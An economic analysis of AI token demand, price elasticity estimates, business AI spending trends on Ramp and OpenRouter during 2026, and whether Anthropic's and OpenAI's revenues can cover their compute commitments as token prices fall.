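On OpenRouter, weekly use rose from 5.4 trillion tokens at the start of December 2025 to 250 trillion in late November 2026, a 46-fold increase. OpenRouter considers agents the most important cause. An agent may reread its earlier work dozens or hundreds of times before it finishes a task.

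Rereading makes token use grow faster than the work. Suppose an agent adds 2,000 tokens to its history at each step and reads the whole history every time. After 50 steps the history is 100,000 tokens long, but the agent has read about 2.5 million tokens:

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2.55 million

A task with 100 steps needs about 10 million, four times as many for twice the steps.

Most of those tokens are cached and therefore cheap, so a move from chat to agents can look like a response to lower prices. In the earlier example at GPT-5.6 Sol's list prices, the agent's request used about 25 times as many tokens as the human's, at about an eighth of the average price per token. A customer who replaced one with the other would appear to have an elasticity of 1.5, though OpenAI hadn't changed any prices.

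Agents could in principle add to demand around the clock, without anyone asking them to. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, looked for this by checking when businesses on Ramp use tokens. If use were spread evenly over the week, Sunday would account for 14%. Sunday's share was 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 and fell to 6.3% by the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its share of ordinary card transactions.

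Employees may still start most of the work even if agents account for 79% of OpenRouter's tokens, as it estimates, because an engineer can start several agents in the morning and check their work after lunch. The weekend share could also be falling because ordinary office firms have started using AI alongside the start-ups that work at weekends. But if employees do still start most of the work, demand depends on how many tasks they can hand out and check, and cheaper tokens don't give them more time to do that.

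### What the statistical estimates say

To measure how price alone affects AI use, economists need price differences unrelated to model quality. Demirer and colleagues found some on OpenRouter, where several companies often host the same open-weight model at different prices. Their data had 32,539 observations, each giving the number of tokens one host processed with one model on one day. They estimated how token use varied with price, after adjusting for each host's speed, delay before answering and maximum prompt length.

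| What else the estimate takes into account | Elasticity |
|---|---|
| The date | 0.55 |
| The date and the model | 1.08 |
| Daily changes in demand for each model, and each host's usual volume for it | 1.11 |

The lowest estimate is misleading because better models tend to cost more and also attract more use, which makes customers look indifferent to price. Comparing hosts of the same model removes most of that problem. Demirer and colleagues prefer an estimate of 1.11, but its standard error is 0.22, so the data are consistent with values from about 0.7 to 1.5.

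The elasticity should be smaller for the whole market than for a single host. Suppose two hosts each sell 100 tokens. If one cuts its price by 10% and gains 11 tokens, 9 of them from the other host, its own elasticity is about 1.1. If both cut their prices by 10%, neither takes tokens from the other, so each gains only 2 and their combined elasticity is about 0.2. The 9 and the 2 are invented, but they illustrate why Demirer and colleagues read their results as evidence against a Jevons effect in the short run.

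OpenRouter is also an unusual place to measure demand. Its software can choose a host automatically, partly by price, so some of the measured response to price comes from the software rather than from customers' decisions. Nagle and Yue (2025) put its share of the inference market at just under 1%, though it has grown a great deal since. The estimates cover only open-weight models, because closed models cost nearly the same wherever customers buy them.

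Other estimates from OpenRouter support the same conclusion. *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, by whoisnnamdi, found an elasticity of almost exactly 1 and calculated that prices explain only 18% of the variation in a given model's token volume. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens, described demand as inelastic overall but reported that some very cheap, fast models had spread into so many products that their total use rose sharply. That study compares different models, which probably makes demand look less sensitive to price than it is.

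All of these estimates may miss slower responses. After a price falls, a company may need months to design and test a product that relies on the lower price, then persuade customers to use it. Demirer and colleagues think this could explain why token use has grown so much from year to year even though daily price changes have little effect. Firms also upgraded to better models during 2025. The average price per token on OpenRouter stayed fairly constant while the typical model in use became much more capable.

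Spending has grown over longer periods. If lower prices had caused all of the eightfold rise on OpenRouter between January and late November 2026, the elasticity would be above 2, but this figure is far too high because the spread of agents also contributed to the rise. In July, before most of the year's price cuts, the market research firm Gartner (2026) forecast that worldwide spending on generative AI models would grow by 117% in 2026.

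More recently, even spending on OpenRouter has levelled off. According to Kedrosky, OpenRouter's own analysis shows the elasticity falling towards zero. But if customers had stopped responding to price, spending should have fallen along with prices. Either token use grew enough for other reasons to offset the lower prices, or the analysis measures how spending, rather than token use, responds to price. On that measure, flat spending would give an elasticity of zero, which is equivalent to about 1 on the usual measure.

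### One lab's sales and the whole market's

A lab deciding whether to cut its prices cares about its own sales, which respond more strongly than total market sales because it can take customers from rivals. Suppose the price elasticity of demand is 3 for a lab that cuts its price alone and 0.8 for the market as a whole.

| What happens | The lab's token sales | The lab's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Only this lab halves its price | 8 times as high | 4 times as high |
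| Every lab halves its price | 1.7 times as high | 13% lower |

Each lab has a good reason to cut its price, but they all earn less when they all do it. A rise in one lab's revenue after a price cut therefore can't show that cheaper tokens increase total spending on AI, since much of that new revenue may have been taken from competitors.

Demirer and colleagues found that new versions of Claude Sonnet mostly took use away from older ones, so they mainly helped Anthropic keep its existing customers. Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 gained many users without an immediate loss to other models, so they enlarged the market, at least at first.

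### Business spending since August

Ramp's data are the best public evidence on what American businesses spend on AI. They come from transactions at more than 85,000 companies, according to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026). Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* (2026) found that businesses' average monthly spending on tokens rose 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026, or about 24% a month.

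That growth stopped abruptly. In October, Kharazian told Phillips that token use had risen for two months while spending on tokens stayed flat, which Ramp had never seen before. The table adds figures from SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch report, and from two later Ramp updates, Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) and *Addressing myths on business AI spend* (2026).

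| Period in 2026 | Growth in spending |
|---|---|
| July | 42% |
| August and September | 1.5% |
| October | 1.65% |
| November | 0.6% |

Spending was still at a record in October, but it grew by only about 4% in the four months to November. At its earlier pace, it would have more than doubled over that period.

Ramp's average price fell by 21% over about a month in October, while spending rose by 1.65%, so businesses must have bought about 29% more tokens. If price were the only cause, the elasticity would be roughly 1.07. But new models and agents presumably accounted for some of the extra tokens, so the response to price alone was probably below 1.

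The slowdown varied by lab. In November, businesses spent 6.2% less with OpenAI and 5.5% more with Anthropic. OpenAI had halved the prices of its main models in September, so the fall in spending is consistent with a price elasticity of demand below 1, but OpenAI was also losing customers to rivals with better models.

### The heaviest spenders

A few companies largely determine these totals. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from companies on Ramp. Most are venture-backed technology, finance and technical services firms, so they are likely to cut back at the same time. If they reduced their spending by 10%, the other businesses would have to spend 40% more to compensate.

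Median monthly spending per employee among the top 1% of companies appeared to fall by 9.7% in August, from $7,976 to $7,205. Ramp warned that the group is small and that the figures change as late transactions arrive. Its first estimate for July was about $7,400, so the fall is less than 3% if we compare the first estimates for each month.

By October the group was spending $10,200 per employee, 9% more than in September. That implies about $9,400 for September, well above Ramp's earlier figures for July and August, even though SaaStr had described July as the peak. Ramp has probably revised the earlier months again, so the size of the August cut is uncertain. In November, spending per employee fell in every group Ramp tracks, including the top 1%.

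In October, the top 10% of businesses spent $801 per employee on AI, while the median firm spent $16.32, up 93 cents in a month. If typical companies spent like today's heaviest users, the labs' revenue would rise enormously, but Kharazian sees little sign of heavy spending spreading beyond a few industries.

### Why spending stopped growing

Holidays explain some of the weakness. Many engineers are away in August, and Ramp has seen similar dips around November and December. Spending per employee also includes subscriptions and rented chips, and Kharazian thinks these caused the November decline, possibly because of Thanksgiving. But holidays can't explain why spending hardly grew in September and October.

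Budgets better explain why spending stays flat while use rises. A team that always spends its full $10,000 monthly token budget buys twice as many tokens when the price halves, so its elasticity is exactly 1. In *TokenBudgeting*, Huang, Brookhart and Patel (2026) spoke to more than 50 business customers in June and found that token budgets had become normal.

Some companies set limits after spending more on AI than they expected. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, according to Ramp, and its chief operating officer said it was hard to connect the spending with better features for customers. Huang and colleagues thought that reports about companies such as Uber and Meta were overstated, and that these companies' problems came from poor incentives that other firms didn't share. If budgets are holding spending back, it could jump when companies set new ones for 2027, provided managers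 think the money was well spent.

Kharazian's view of cheaper models has shifted. In September, Ramp reported that businesses were making cheaper models the default for their staff. By December, he considered price cuts on both frontier and small models a better explanation for lower spending than a switch to cheaper models. Frontier models' share of spending had risen slightly in October, to 69.5%. Their share of a firm's AI spending also tends to grow as the firm gains experience, from 25% after the first month in which it spends $100 to 64% by month 21.

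Customer loyalty to the best models helps the labs as long as those models remain expensive, but it won't protect revenue if the labs keep cutting their prices.

Growth in a typical firm's AI spending also slows over time, from an average of 23.6% a month in the first year to 6.8% by month 18. Even 6.8% a month would more than double spending in a year, so this slowdown alone doesn't explain why growth has been about 1% a month since August. Fewer new firms are also starting to pay for AI. The share of businesses on Ramp that pay for it rose by only one percentage point in October, to 56.8%.

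Spending might also be higher if the labs had more computing capacity. Many Claude users had reached their usage limits by November, and a price cut can't bring in more revenue from a customer who has already reached a limit. Anthropic's sales may therefore understate how much its customers would like to buy. This explanation fits OpenAI less well, since fewer of its customers complained about limits and its sales on Ramp fell.

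### Beyond programming

In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department, and they were spending less than in the summer. For spending to grow quickly again, other departments will probably have to find uses worth as much to them as programming agents are to engineers.

Customer support is the most promising so far. Its share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, which Kharazian thinks may come from chatbots. He doubts that support alone can produce large gains for OpenAI and Anthropic, because chatbots can often use cheap, fast models. At list prices, a Claude Opus 5.5 token costs 40 times as much as a GPT-6 Luna token. If an engineering team stops buying a million Opus tokens, a support team would have to buy 40 million Luna tokens to replace the spending.

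## Can the labs' revenue cover their compute bills if prices keep falling?

Anthropic's revenue covers its compute bill, while OpenAI's total costs are more than double its revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1.72 in revenue for each dollar it spent on compute. Excluding share-based pay and charitable charges, its profit was 15% of revenue. A 15% price cut that brought in no new business would have eliminated that profit, and the average price of its tokens has fallen by much more than 15% since the summer. Both labs therefore depend on selling far more tokens.

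### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's prospectus and its November amendment show how its revenue and costs changed during the year. The revenue and operating results in the table come from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The second-quarter compute bill comes from *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), and the third-quarter bill from *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026). The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

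| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 1.40 | −$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 2.08 | $1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 1.72 | −$0.6 billion |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) covers the first half of the year. Adding the third quarter's $9.863 billion gives the nine-month total of $18.808 billion that 吕 reports, so the compute figures agree.

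Subtracting the $2.4 billion that Anthropic spent on serving customers in the first half from its total compute bill leaves about $6.5 billion for research compute. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) likewise reports that serving customers took less than a third of the bill. Kahn puts research compute for the same period at $9.7 billion, but that is more than the whole compute bill, so the figure is probably the entire research and development budget, including salaries.

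Anthropic's revenue didn't cover its compute bill in late 2025. Tully gives two figures for its fourth-quarter revenue per dollar of compute, $0.67 and $0.69. The ratio then tripled in six months.

The much larger losses in some headlines have little to do with computing. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half and $23.3 billion for the third quarter, mainly because it had borrowed money through notes that convert into shares. The notes gained value as the company did, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though it used no cash. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash in the first half, or about $3.45 billion after spending on property and equipment.

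### Cheaper inference has helped Anthropic so far

Anthropic's serving costs were $2.4 billion in the first half, for a serving margin of about 85%. Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, presents this margin as an answer to people who doubted the business. It rules out one worry, that Anthropic sells tokens for less than they cost to produce.

A year earlier, the serving margin was only about 12%. Kahn reports that serving costs rose 135% over the year, which implies they were about $1.0 billion in the first half of 2025, when revenue was $1.16 billion. For each dollar of revenue, serving costs fell from 88 cents to 15 cents over the year.

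Anthropic achieved this even though it had cut the list price of its Opus models by two thirds. Its costs must have fallen faster than the prices its customers paid. Without token volumes, outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from better software, newer chips or fuller batches. Some of the gain could also come from how Anthropic divides the cost of shared machines between serving customers and research.

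Anthropic can't repeat a gain of this size, because cutting serving costs by another 48% would save it only 7 cents per dollar of today's revenue on the tokens it already sells. A 48% fall in its prices would lose it 48 cents per dollar on those tokens, and competition can still lower its prices a great deal.

### What went wrong in the third quarter

Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, compared with 144% in the second. Its compute bill grew 76%, so revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to $1.72.

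Lower prices explain about a sixth of that fall, based on Anthropic's own estimate. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic estimates contractual discounts and lower prices on new models reduced its revenue by about $600 million. Without them, its revenue would have been $17.6 billion and the ratio would have been 1.78.

The $600 million probably leaves out customers who moved to a cheaper model whose price hadn't changed. It also covers very little of the autumn's price competition, because Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 only nine days before the quarter ended. According to Parekh's figures, its token prices fell 49% between late August and late November, so the effect should be much larger in the fourth quarter.

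The high price of short-term computing mattered more, though Anthropic doesn't say how large a premium it paid on the $5.0 billion it bought. If the premium was 50%, the same machines would have cost $3.3 billion under long contracts, and the ratio would have been 2.07, almost the same as in the second quarter. If the premium was 25%, the ratio would have been 1.91. Both calculations overstate the effect if Anthropic was already paying for some short-term capacity in the spring.

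Mowshowitz blames Anthropic's slower growth on a period when its models were less useful relative to its rivals'. He cites the poor reception of several versions of Opus, restrictions on how customers' data could be handled with Fable, and the strength of GPT-6 Astra. He expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

The operating loss is a poor sign of trouble because it includes $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without them, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its adjusted profit, which also excludes share-based pay, rose from about $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion, but the adjusted margin fell from 19% to 15%.

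### OpenAI's revenue stops growing

OpenAI is still private, so outsiders know its finances mainly from leaks. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November. That was roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below what OpenAI had expected, which implies a forecast of about $62 billion.

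OpenAI calculates its annualised revenue by adding income from active subscriptions to a projection of metered use based on recent weeks, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). The figure is therefore not the money OpenAI has received over a year, and it can change quickly when customers use more or fewer tokens.

The labs' results for the third quarter were very different:

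| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | Probably less than $12.5 billion |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Share of operating costs covered by revenue | 97% | Less than half |

The OpenAI revenue figure is one-fourth of $50 billion, or $12.5 billion. OpenAI probably earned less than that over the full quarter, since its sales grew about 50% from the second quarter to the third. Its revenue has covered less than half of its costs for some time. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites leaked audited accounts that show OpenAI had $13.07 billion of revenue and $34 billion of costs in 2025. Nearly half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing.

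### Did lower prices cause OpenAI's shortfall?

OpenAI halved the prices of its main models on 22 September, about a week before its revenue stopped growing, so the price cuts are a plausible cause.

OpenAI doesn't publish how much of its revenue comes from metered use, so any estimate of how price cuts affect its total revenue has to assume a share. If the share was a third, every metered price halved, and customers bought 29% more tokens, as businesses on Ramp did over about a month in the autumn, total revenue would fall by about 12%. That would explain roughly half of the gap between OpenAI's revenue and its forecast. But OpenAI sets its own prices, and if it had already planned the cuts when it made the forecast, they explain much less of the gap.

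Losing customers probably hurt OpenAI at least as much as falling prices did. Anthropic also lowered its prices in September, so falling prices alone would have hurt both labs, but businesses on Ramp spent 5.5% more with Anthropic in November and 6.2% less with OpenAI.

The launch of GPT-6.2 can't explain all of the weakness either, because OpenAI released it around mid-November, when revenue had already been flat for about six weeks. Claude Opus 5.5 better explains October, since it took a third of spending on OpenRouter within four weeks of its release. The poor reception of GPT-6.2 then made it harder for OpenAI to win those customers back. Insiders also told the Journal that existing customers hadn't increased their spending, which is consistent with the budget limits many companies set during the year.

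None of this explains most of OpenAI's losses. If it had met its forecast, it would have earned about $3 billion more per quarter, but its operating loss in the third quarter was $13.5 billion.

OpenAI's cash burn supports the same conclusion. Forlini reports that the company now expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, while Axios put the figure at $14 billion in March. Two months of revenue 20% below forecast would account for about $2 billion of the $31 billion increase. The two projections may use different definitions, and sales could also have fallen short earlier in the year. But the rest must come mainly from higher spending, most of it presumably on computing for research and customers.

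### Why labs can't simply stop research

A lab with an 85% serving margin seems able to become very profitable by cutting research. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic would have kept another $6.5 billion if it had spent nothing on research compute and been able to return the machines used for it.

But the high margin depends on having one of the best models. Customers pay Anthropic more per token than they pay other sellers for last year's performance. According to Epoch AI, the quality-adjusted price falls 13-fold a year, which *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) converts to about 47% a quarter. A lab that stopped improving its models would gradually have to match the falling price.

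Falling prices could erase profits very quickly. In the second quarter, Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion and about $3.8 billion of costs besides computing and share-based pay. If serving customers took the same share of the compute bill as in the first half, it cost $1.5 billion. Without research compute, Anthropic's profit before share-based pay would then have been $6.3 billion instead of $2.2 billion. If revenue and serving costs fell by 47% a quarter from there and other costs stayed the same, that $6.3 billion profit would drop to about $1.5 billion in the next quarter and become a loss of about $1 billion in the one after.

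This is close to a worst case. Many customers would take longer than three months to leave, and a lab that stopped doing research could also lay off its researchers. But the calculation assumes that Anthropic could return its research machines, which its largest contracts don't allow.

Anthropic seems to see research as essential to its survival. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve its own models. Anthropic and its rivals push each other to keep spending. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You puts the growth of OpenAI's compute spending at threefold a year. The labs could all save money without falling behind if they slowed down together, but a lab that slows down alone risks losing its best-paying customers.

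### Can a model earn back its development cost?

A lab has to recover what it spends on a model while customers still want that model. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and replaced it as its flagship within about four months. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) concludes that GPT-5 probably didn't earn back its development cost in that time.

Their first estimates, in January, were more favourable to OpenAI. In March, they raised their estimate of inference costs after hearing from people familiar with the matter. Their revised estimate of gross margin, the share of revenue left after compute costs, was about 30%. Software companies typically have gross margins of 60% to 80%.

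The higher a lab's margin, the less it has to sell to recover the cost of developing a model. If a model cost $1 billion to develop and is replaced after four months, the lab needs $3.3 billion in revenue from it at a 30% margin, or about $830 million a month. At an 85% margin, it needs $1.2 billion, or about $290 million a month.

The result for GPT-5 may be too harsh, because a lab that replaces a model after four months can still use the research behind it to build the next one. Comparing a lab's total income with its total research spending avoids having to assign each experiment to a model.

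Anthropic passes that broader test. In the first half of 2026, it had $13.9 billion left after serving customers, about twice what it spent on research compute. This comparison is demanding because Anthropic's sales in that period came largely from models it had developed earlier, when its research cost much less.

If prices had been 48% lower at the same volume, though, Anthropic would have had $6.1 billion left, slightly less than the cost of its research compute alone. A model that would earn back its cost at its launch price may not do so if a rival soon forces that price down.

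### A stress test

Anthropic's second quarter was its only profitable one of the past seven, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

The test assumes that the average price Anthropic receives falls by 48%. That is how far the average price fell on Ramp between late February and October, and close to the fall in Anthropic's own token prices in the autumn. The other assumptions are:

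- The price cut applies to all of Anthropic's revenue.
- Serving customers takes $1.5 billion of the $5.6 billion compute bill, and research takes $4.1 billion.
- Other costs stay at $3.8 billion, leaving out share-based pay.

| Case | Revenue | Compute | Revenue per dollar of compute | Left after all costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter, as reported | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 2.08 | $2.2 billion |
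| Price falls 48%, same volume | $6.0 billion | $5.6 billion | 1.08 | −$3.4 billion |
| Price falls 48%, volume rises 1.9-fold on extra machines | $11.6 billion | $7.0 billion | 1.66 | $0.8 billion |
| Price falls 48%, volume and throughput both rise 1.9-fold | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 2.08 | $2.2 billion |

If volume did not grow, Anthropic's revenue would still cover its compute bill, but not its staff and other costs as well. It would lose $3.4 billion a quarter, even with a serving margin of about 75%.

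About a fifth of Anthropic's revenue comes from subscriptions and other sources that wouldn't necessarily fall as soon as token prices did. If the metered 80% fell by 48% and the rest stayed the same, the ratio would be 1.28, and Anthropic would still lose about $2.3 billion.

Anthropic would have to sell 1.9 times as many tokens to restore its revenue. Those sales would also restore the ratio of 2.08 if its machines became 1.9 times as productive. If each token still needed as much computing as before, Anthropic would have to rent more machines and sell about 2.9 times as many tokens to restore the ratio.

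Higher throughput doesn't help much if customers don't want more tokens. If the machines became 1.9 times as productive and volume stayed the same, Anthropic could serve everyone with about half as many machines. If it could return the rest, it would save $0.7 billion, and its quarterly loss would shrink from $3.4 billion to $2.6 billion. Under a take-or-pay contract it couldn't, so it would have to use the spare machines for research or leave them idle.

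### Adding the bills that are still to come

Anthropic's compute bill is about to grow. MarketWatch reports that $69.8 billion of its commitments falls due in the year to September 2027, or about $17.5 billion a quarter, up from the $9.9 billion it spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026. The $69.8 billion figure comes from the same amendment as the third-quarter results, and Anthropic's second update raised it by only about 1%. The next table uses the amendment's figures to estimate the sales Anthropic would need to pay these bills.

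The estimates assume that other costs stay at the third-quarter rate of about $18.4 billion a year, and that Anthropic keeps all its contracts and buys no compute beyond them. They count all committed payments as compute bills, which nearly all of them are. Volumes are multiples of what Anthropic sold in the third quarter, when its annualized revenue was $67.8 billion.

| Goal | Average revenue needed per year | Volume at third-quarter prices | Volume at prices 48% lower |
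|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the bills to September 2027 from revenue | $88 billion | 1.3 times | 2.5 times |
| Pay the bills to the end of 2030 from revenue | $124 billion | 1.8 times | 3.5 times |
| Pay the bills to the end of 2030, using up its cash as well | $74 billion | 1.1 times | 2.1 times |

The last row includes the $131.9 billion that Anthropic held at the end of September and the $81 billion that Landymore says it raised in its public offering. With that cash, Anthropic could pay its bills until the end of 2030 with only about 10% more revenue than in the third quarter. But it would then have no money left and would still owe roughly $450 billion over the following 15 years.

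Lower prices make the compute bills much harder to cover, though not obviously impossible. At third-quarter prices, revenue growth of about 11% a quarter would cover the first year's bills. If prices dropped by 48% at the start of the year and stayed there, volume would have to grow by about 40% a quarter. Anthropic's sales grew by about 52% in the third quarter, after adding back the $600 million lost to price cuts, so volume would have to keep growing nearly that fast for another year.

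If prices fell by 48% every eight months, volume would have to rise about 2.7-fold a year just to keep revenue level. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms raise efficiency about threefold a year, which could allow the same machines to produce those extra tokens. Anthropic would still need customers to buy them. That seems possible but leaves little room for revenue growth, because Ramp's October figures show token use rising quickly while spending barely moved.

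Anthropic may also need more capacity than it has committed to buy. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in compute payments outside the stated total. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, told clients that his valuation of Anthropic could fall from $1.42 trillion to $1.27 trillion if spending exceeded $600 billion before 2031 and revenue didn't keep up. Spending would pass that level only if most of the extra payments fell due by then. Even in that case, Rolfes did not predict that Anthropic would go bankrupt.

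### The condition for solvency

Four things determine how much revenue a lab earns from its machines:

revenue per dollar of compute = price per token × tokens per machine-hour × share of machine time sold ÷ cost per machine-hour

When token prices halve, a lab has to make up for it by getting twice as many tokens from each machine, selling twice as much of its machine time, or paying half as much for the machines. Long contracts largely rule out the third option. Using more machine time for customers leaves less for research, unless the machines would otherwise be idle.

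A lab pays its way without outside money if:

revenue per dollar of compute ≥ 1 + (other costs ÷ compute bill)

In the third quarter, Anthropic spent about $9.9 billion on compute and $4.6 billion on other costs, so it needed revenue of 1.47 times its compute bill to break even. Its revenue was 1.72 times that bill. If it had sold a fifth fewer tokens from the same machines, the ratio would have fallen to 1.38 and it would have lost money, just as if it had cut prices by a fifth at the same sales volume.

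If other costs don't rise, the required ratio falls to about 1.26 as the compute bill grows to about $17.5 billion a quarter. Anthropic can then accept a smaller margin on its computing, but it needs more revenue because the bill is much larger.

A lab whose revenue doesn't cover its compute bills can keep operating until its money runs out. It stays solvent if, at every date, its starting cash plus the funding and revenue it has received so far is at least as large as the total of the bills that have fallen due. Even a lab with enough revenue over ten years to cover all its bills can run out of money if a large payment is due before enough of that revenue comes in.

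If prices were 48% lower and customers bought no more tokens than in the third quarter, Anthropic would fall about $53 billion short in the year to September 2027 and about $100 billion short in each year after that. Its reserves would cover the shortfall until around the spring of 2029. It could make them last longer by giving notice to SpaceX or borrowing from suppliers, but buying more computing would use them up sooner.

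OpenAI is already drawing on its reserves. A source told Forlini that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet, presumably mostly cash and investments. At the current burn rate of $45 billion a year, that would last almost three years. If the burn doubled every year, the money would run out in early 2028.

OpenAI may raise more before then, since it plans to go public in 2027. But investors have become harder to persuade. 吕 reports that OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and the target valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, and that by early December it was still struggling to complete the round. Even the full $20 billion would cover little more than five months of its current cash burn.
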